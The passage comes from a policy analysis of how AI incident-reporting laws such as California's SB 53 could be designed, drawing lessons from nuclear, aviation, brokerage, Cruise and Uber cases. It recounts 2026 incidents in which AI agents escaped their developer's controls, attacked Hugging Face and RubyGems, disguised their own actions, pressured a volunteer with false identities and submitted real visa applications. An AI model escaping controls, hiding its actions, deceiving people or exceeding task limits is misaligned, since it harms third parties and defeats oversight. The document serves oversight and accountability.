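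Neither a fine of this size nor SB 53's maximum of $1 million would deter a large AI developer. Cruise suffered because it needed a permit, which frontier developers do not need.

### Uber relabels a breach

In November 2016 two hackers told Uber they had stolen its data, which turned out to cover 57 million passengers and drivers. Ten days earlier Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the Federal Trade Commission about a previous breach. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards people who find security flaws and report them responsibly. The hackers signed agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

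Bug bounties are good internal governance because they give outsiders a safe way to report flaws, and companies don't usually have to tell the government each time they pay one. By treating the theft as a bug bounty case, Uber made a reportable breach look like routine security work. The company's new management disclosed the breach a year later, and Uber paid $148 million to settle with the states.

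Uber dealt with its hackers privately, which did not protect other companies. US prosecutors said the same hackers later broke into Lynda.com, an online training company, and tried to extort it too.

A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission's investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. On appeal, he argued among other things that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in March 2025. The prosecution was unusual and depended on the open federal investigation. An executive who hid an AI incident while nobody was investigating the company might not have committed the same crimes.

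### What would transfer to AI?

| Case | Internal body | Mandatory report | Protected material | Outside supervisor | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | INPO, run by the industry | Notice within 1 to 8 hours; written report within 60 days | INPO's evaluations and analyses | NRC | False statements hid the danger at Davis-Besse |
| Airlines | Company safety programmes | Immediate notice of accidents and some serious incidents | Pilots' reports to NASA | FAA; the Safety Board investigates | United's warning did not reach TWA |
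| Boeing | Employees acting for the FAA | Safety-critical design information, under the 2020 law | Trade secrets | FAA | The FAA did not learn how dangerous MCAS was |
| Stockbrokers | Compliance departments, under FINRA | Significant violations, within 30 days | Firms' reports, which FINRA doesn't publish | SEC, which also supervises FINRA | Neither regulator stopped Stanford for years |
| Cruise | Safety and legal teams | Crash report within a day, then an update | Business secrets | Federal road safety agency; California | Reports left out the dragging |
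| Uber | Security team and bug bounty | Breach notices under state laws | Legal advice | Federal Trade Commission; states | Staff disguised a theft as a bug bounty |

Nuclear engineering is a much more mature field than AI. The NRC can require operators to call when a reactor's protection system trips, because every reactor has one and engineers agree on what it is for. AI developers have no standard set of safety systems, and nobody knows which odd model behaviour will turn out to matter. This makes it harder to write a good list of reportable events, but some are already clear enough, such as an agent getting onto a network that its developer had closed to it. The field's immaturity also weakens the case for letting developers decide what to report, because they can't yet tell which events are harmless either.

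There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a private body like INPO could easily bring them together. But in 1979 most American utilities had local monopolies, so they lost no business by teaching a distant utility to run its reactor better. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and one company's account of how an agent escaped may show the other how it trains its models. Stockbrokers also compete, and their system depends much more on compulsion than INPO's does.

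INPO also works because its members expect to suffer for one another's mistakes. An accident at one plant could turn the public against them all, and federal law can make each reactor's owner contribute more than $150 million towards the damage from an accident at another company's reactor. AI developers share some political risk, as the calls for regulation after the Hugging Face breach showed. But they have no common insurance fund, and a developer may gain customers when a rival has an embarrassing accident. The reactor start-ups' hesitation about INPO suggests that even in the nuclear industry, new companies don't automatically feel this shared risk.

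The greatest difference may be the regulator's expertise. The NRC has two resident inspectors at each operating plant. Because they know the plant, they can read an INPO evaluation and notice when it describes a fault the utility never reported. California's Office of Emergency Services has nobody stationed at a frontier developer, and SB 53 gives it no power to send anyone.

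## How could a reporting duty be designed to work?

California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to collect incident reports but gives it few ways to act on them. On 18 September 2026, less than nine months after the law took effect, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the AI safety laws, including SB 53. He asked for a definition of critical safety incident that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported.

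The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that developers report more kinds of incident and report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters. It also recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

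LawAI responded to the order by proposing its own amendments to SB 53. GovAI published its brief on the day Newsom signed the order, and addressed it to the EU and other American states as well as California. At the end of November all three were still only recommendations in California, where legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with legislators to put "full incident reporting" into law. Newsom had already signed two related bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, but they deal with auditors rather than incident reports. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in regulation.

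| Design choice | LawAI | GovAI | California's November report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Listed events, even if harmless, plus near misses | Adds near misses | More kinds of incident |
| Models in training or internal use | Developers must report their incidents | Developers must report their incidents | Outside testing at every stage |
| Deadline | 15 days, as now | Encourages early reports | 48 hours for critical incidents |
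| Investigation | Cal OES can compel records and testimony | Independent investigation of serious cases | Cal OES investigates after a shutdown order |
| Sharing lessons | Confidential alerts to exposed developers | Lessons go to the whole industry | Cal OES updates its safety guidance after a shutdown order |
| Help in bringing incidents to light | Duty to have reasonable detection procedures | Trial safe harbours | Whistleblower protection for contractors and former staff |

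### Three incidents under three rules

If an event isn't reportable, the deadline and the penalty don't matter. SB 53 mostly requires reports after somebody has come to harm. LawAI would instead require a report whenever one of these happens:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, alters them or copies them out.
- A model gets around its developer's controls.
- A model carries out a cyberattack on its own.
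- An incident damages or disrupts critical infrastructure.

A developer can observe these events without judging whether they show "materially increased catastrophic risk", the test that made the Hugging Face breach hard to classify. LawAI would also make some harms reportable well below SB 53's threshold of 50 victims or a billion dollars. For example, a single death would be reportable if a model materially contributed to it through a cyberattack.

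The table applies three possible rules to three incidents from 2026. The harm-based rule uses SB 53's thresholds for injury and damage, and the event-based rule uses LawAI's list of events. The near-miss rule covers anything that could foreseeably have led to serious harm or to one of those events.

| Incident | Harm-based rule | Event-based rule | Near-miss rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No | Yes | Yes, starting with the warning signs in May |
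| RubyGems | No | Probably | Yes |
| Visa applications | No | Unclear | Arguable |

The harm-based rule misses all three. A legislature could lower the threshold so that two weeks of a security team's time counted as enough harm, which would cover the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI would have had to ask Hugging Face about its losses to know whether it had to report the attack. Reporting would also still depend on luck, since the same escape would be reportable only if the agents found a badly defended company.

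The event-based rule covers the attack on Hugging Face, but it would also have applied more than six weeks earlier. By 26 May, some of OpenAI's agents had used a software flaw to reach the internet, which already bypassed the developer's controls. A report then would have come when the escape had hurt nobody and there was still time to ask what the agents might do next.

The RubyGems incident is a little harder to classify. Flooding a software library with packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, looks like a cyberattack, but OpenAI said its agents had been carrying out "benign tasks", and the theft apparently failed. A law that covered attempted attacks would remove most of the doubt, and the near-miss rule covers the failed theft in any case. However, whatever the trigger, a company can't report an attack it doesn't know its agents carried out, and OpenAI may not have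 known in May.

Whether LawAI's rule covers the visa applications depends on what "controls" means. According to Hoefer, Anthropic's model submitted them in May and August. Anyone can fill in the real form, so the model didn't break into anything. The rule would apply if Anthropic had blocked the live site and the model had found a way around the block, but it might not if Anthropic had only told the model to use the practice form. The federal guidance of October 2026 is clearer here because its definition also covers the policies an operator sets to limit a task. A legislature that wanted reports of such cases could use that wording.

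LawAI would also require developers to report near misses and any other incident that they think bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. A company can easily apply this test because it depends only on the company's own opinion. That also makes it hard to enforce, since an official would have to prove that the company had privately thought the incident important. The test makes sense as an addition to the list of events but would be a poor substitute for it.

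### Too many trivial reports

A wider trigger could produce more reports than officials can handle. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs in July, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. In one run, an agent used false identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code for an open-source project. He refused, and investigators found no harm from any of the runs. At that rate, a developer that made 10,000 runs would have about 820 to report.

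That rate probably overstates the problem, because the institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do. Many of the 820 runs would also share a cause, so a company could describe those in one report with a count. A small office could read reports on all of OpenAI's more than 80 reported losses of control.

The law could also require a prompt report when an agent reaches an outside system or defeats a control, and a quarterly list of lesser near misses. Most entries on the list might be dull, but a reader could notice the same weak safeguard recurring. LawAI proposes letting Cal OES add categories of incident by regulation, without waiting for the legislature. Cal OES would need a similar power to remove categories that prove useless, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did in 2000.

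### Which models and whose agents

SB 53 requires reports only about models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. LawAI points out that public data does not confirm whether the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was that large. If it wasn't, OpenAI might have had no duty to report the model's actions, even under a much better definition of an incident. Developers are also learning to get more capability from the same computing power, so smaller models will probably become as dangerous as today's largest.

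LawAI would therefore attach the duty to the company. Any business that qualified as a frontier developer would have to report incidents involving any of its foundation models, including those still in training. A company would then not need to work out which of its models an agent was running before it knew whether the law applied. For the EU, LawAI suggests covering models that a company uses only internally if they have a substantial, foreseeable impact there.

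Neither change would reach someone who downloads an open model and builds an agent with it. Hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments, according to Matias and Zhang. California's legislators anticipated part of this problem, writing in the findings reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day need further legislation.

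Extending the full duty to every user of an open model would be a mistake. A hobbyist has no safety team, and the model's developer can't see the logs on a user's computer. The victim of an agent built on an open model is more likely to know about the incident than anyone the law could require to report it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a complementary approach called citizen reporting, in which the public, journalists and watchdogs report incidents to an independent body. In its survey, CSET found only two organisations actively collecting such reports about AI. California already has a public portal, so it could start by requiring Cal OES to read the reports victims submit.

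### Why 48 hours could matter

The effect of a deadline depends on when it starts. On 5 July OpenAI's responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service that supplied its agents with software. If that counted as discovering an incident, a 48-hour deadline would have expired on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. SB 53's 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

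A notice might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI knew about the compromise and restarted its tests on 7 July anyway. But an official with the power to question the company could have asked why it thought it had found every way out.

A two-stage report is the usual answer to developers' objection that a short deadline takes engineers away from an emergency to fill in forms. The EU's code of practice and American nuclear rules already require one. The objection would be a good one if a full explanation were due within two days, but the first notice would cover only what is known, whether the incident is continuing, which outside systems the agents may have reached and whom officials can phone. Somebody who isn't fixing the problem can send it. OpenAI warned JFrog about the flaw in its software within a day of finding the compromise, so it should have been able to send a short message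 to an authority too.

OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings about the Medicare breach sooner, according to Fischer and Presta. A first notice will sometimes be wrong, so the law should let the company correct it without a penalty if the company believed it was true when reporting. Otherwise, lawyers will spend the 48 hours removing anything that might turn out to be untrue.

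A deadline for reporting to the state helps the victim only if the state passes the report on. Under LawAI's amendments, Cal OES could alert other developers exposed to the same vulnerability, but a developer whose agents had attacked an organisation would not have to notify it. California could have known about the Medicare breach in August while Services Australia still knew nothing. The law should require the developer to separately notify any outside organisation whose systems or data an agent may have reached, as soon as the developer can identify it. The police might occasionally need this notice delayed, but the developer should have to request the delay.

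### What the full report should contain

The second report could come some weeks later. Eurasia Review recommends a standard account of what the agent was assigned to do, which boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the incident was contained and what effects it had. This would let officials compare failures across developers. An account of the visa applications might record the instructions, the failed practice form, the address of the real form and the number of submissions.

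A company can only write this if it has kept the evidence. According to Hoefer, the October federal guidance asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what agents did and analyse the root cause. It also asks them to strengthen their controls before restarting the systems. LawAI would require developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years, while GovAI wants the law to specify which data they must keep. These details matter because some of the agents at Hugging Face disguised their own actions, and a log that an agent can edit is poor evidence of what it did.

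GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions. Hugging Face and RubyGems both had to wait to learn whose agents had attacked them. If victims could reliably trace an agent to its developer, they could ask the developer for help at once, and the developer would find it harder to stay silent.

### Who should receive and protect the reports?

Wei and Heim's framework for designing reporting systems has seven parts: the system's goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close the event came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens afterwards. They suggest that a government may need several systems, each with one goal, because learning and accountability call for conflicting designs.

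A reporting duty for AI could have two channels. Developers would have to report incidents to a regulator, giving it the facts it needs to protect people. Engineers could also send frank accounts to a separate body that can't punish anyone, which would help it learn how mistakes happen, such as why a tired engineer dismissed an alert. Aviation uses a similar division, and protected analyses like those hospitals produce would fit the second channel.

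Several authorities may want the same facts, though. In October the White House put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for developers to report incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer. Three other federal bodies set up voluntary channels. A company might therefore report the same escape to the federal government, the EU and up to three states. Governments could agree on one form and let a company send it to all of them at once, but the agencies would still have to decide who acts on it. OpenAI has called for common global standards for incident reporting, according to LawAI.

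Private sharing between developers is useful but doesn't replace a reporting duty. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats involving unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute found in November 2025 that it was unclear how the companies used the agreement in practice. A developer could report an escaped agent under one of these categories, but the agreement doesn't clearly cover what a company's own agents did to a third party.

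Leaks are a serious risk for any office that collects reports about security flaws. SB 53 already requires Cal OES to restrict reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The first notice can also leave out anything that would help an attacker, and the company can show the technical details to a few cleared specialists in person. These precautions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. But the software flaw that let OpenAI's agents out was dangerous whether or not California knew about it, and other users of the software were safer once its maker knew about it.

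### Investigators who can use the information

Reports are of little use to an authority that can't understand them. Kolt and colleagues propose giving government bodies the resources to protect, analyse and respond to what developers disclose. This would cost money, and Cal OES would have to compete with AI companies for the people it needs. As a partial solution, LawAI suggests letting the office retain outside experts.

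LawAI also proposes letting Cal OES compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved, order a developer to investigate particular questions, and publish its findings. These powers would have filled the main gap in the METR and Redwood inquiry at OpenAI, which could not cover the escapes in May or what the company planned to fix. GovAI recommends independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough, in both the EU and American states.

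California's November report is narrower on this point, at least as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes it. Cal OES would have to investigate after each shutdown order, draw lessons and update its safety guidance. But an order would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The attack on Hugging Face was over before any official could have ordered a shutdown, so this provision alone might not have led to an investigation.

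Investigators' independence matters as much as their powers. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies to keep getting work, CalMatters reported. The November report suggests that the state might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them. Licensed auditors would also give state regulators unredacted findings. The same arrangement would suit incident investigations, where the company has even more reason to prefer a sympathetic investigator.

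An investigation helps other developers only if they learn what it found. According to LawAI, California can currently share incident reports with the federal government but not with a developer exposed to the same failure, and it is unclear whether it can share them with other states. LawAI's proposed amendments would allow both, and would let Cal OES publish anonymised findings quickly in urgent cases. Because there are only a few leading developers, readers may soon work out which company is involved, but an alert can still describe a dangerous software configuration without saying whose agents found it. It would also be useful to require a plan for fixing the failure and then check that the company has carried it out, as GovAI proposes.

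### When silence is cheaper

A company that weighs only money will report an incident when reporting costs less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose, using invented figures, that a report costs $1 million in engineers' and lawyers' time and that a company that doesn't report has a 20% chance of getting caught. California's maximum fine of $1 million then gives an expected penalty of $200,000, so the company stays silent. In the EU, a company with €10 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €300 million. The same 20% chance gives an expected penalty of €60 million, so the company reports.

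This leaves out the largest cost of reporting, which is that it may lead to lawsuits and fines over the incident itself. Suppose the incident would cost the company another $20 million, half in official penalties and half in compensation to victims. If the company reports, it pays $21 million in total. If it stays silent and is found out, it pays the $20 million plus California's fine for not reporting, which also adds up to $21 million. The company would therefore have no financial reason to report even if it were certain to be found out.

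A safe harbour lowers the cost of reporting. The table shows how likely discovery must be before reporting becomes cheaper than staying silent. It uses the same invented costs, treats one dollar as equal to one euro, and assumes that authorities always impose the maximum fine for not reporting.

| Maximum fine for not reporting | No safe harbour | Protection from official penalties | Protection from all liability |
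|---|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | Never cheaper | More than 52% | More than 5% |
| EU, €300 million | More than 7% | More than 3% | More than 0.3% |

Total protection works well in this calculation, but at the victims' expense. Hugging Face would lose its claim against OpenAI because OpenAI had obeyed the law. Protection from official penalties alone is fairer, but in California it would persuade the company to report only if it expected more than a 50% chance of being caught. A higher fine is a better way to provide the remaining incentive. With a 20% chance of discovery and no safe harbour, California's maximum fine would have to exceed $85 million to make reporting cheaper than staying silent.

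The table also shows why a reporting duty should address developers' fear of litigation. California has already used OpenAI's disclosures against it. A limited safe harbour could prevent officials from fining a company for an incident it reported fully and on time, while leaving victims free to sue. It should not cover a company that lied, reported late or kept repeating the same failure. GovAI recommends only a trial of safe harbours, which seems wise because nobody knows how AI companies would respond.

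Other proposals offer less protection. Kolt and colleagues suggest shielding companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. LawAI suggests that the EU's AI Office could state in guidance that it will treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring rather than punishing them. The Office could easily make this promise without new legislation, but a later official could just as easily abandon it, so a company's lawyers would probably give it little weight.

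Real companies care about customers, staff and future regulation as well as fines, and many of their employees would want to warn a victim even if doing so lost the company money. But a new shutdown power could discourage reporting if companies feared that a prompt report might lead officials to switch off a valuable model. According to UA.News, the November report tries to limit this danger by requiring the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat and letting developers challenge an order in court. Officials would also need a reputation for using the power rarely.

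### Finding what a company has missed or hidden

A bigger fine has little effect if the chance of getting caught is close to zero. For an incident inside the company, that chance depends heavily on staff speaking up. CalMatters reports that California's panel wants to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. This would help because outside firms run some of the tests in which agents escape, and people often feel freer to speak after they leave a company.

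SB 53 mainly protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, so an engineer who reported that her company had hidden something like the RubyGems attack might not be protected. If legislators adopt a list of reportable events, they should also protect anyone who reasonably believes that the company has failed to report one and tells the authority.

Honest companies also miss incidents. Anthropic missed the false tip to the Philadelphia police for 72 days. LawAI wants developers to maintain "reasonable incident detection procedures", so that they can't avoid the duty by not looking for incidents. "Reasonable" is vague, and a company could spend years arguing over what it means. Regulators could make it more concrete by requiring an alarm, like the one OpenAI had by October, that goes off whenever an agent in training contacts the internet unexpectedly.

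A duty to detect also addresses the worry that reporting will make companies test less. If every discovery creates legal trouble, a manager may prefer a less demanding test or none at all. A minimum standard for testing would remove some of that choice. SB 53 requires summaries of whatever internal assessments a company makes. LawAI also proposes replacing these summaries with quarterly reports on every category of catastrophic risk, including risks from automated AI research. A company would have to update Cal OES within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially above the level it had last reported.

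The law should still leave room for tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Before a test, a developer could record in a dated plan which behaviour it hopes to provoke and which systems the agents may access. It would not have to report a model that tried to deceive its overseers within those limits, but it would have to report one that reached a third party's server, whatever the test was for. These plans would take researchers some time to write, but they would make it harder for a developer to claim afterwards that an escape was part of the experiment.
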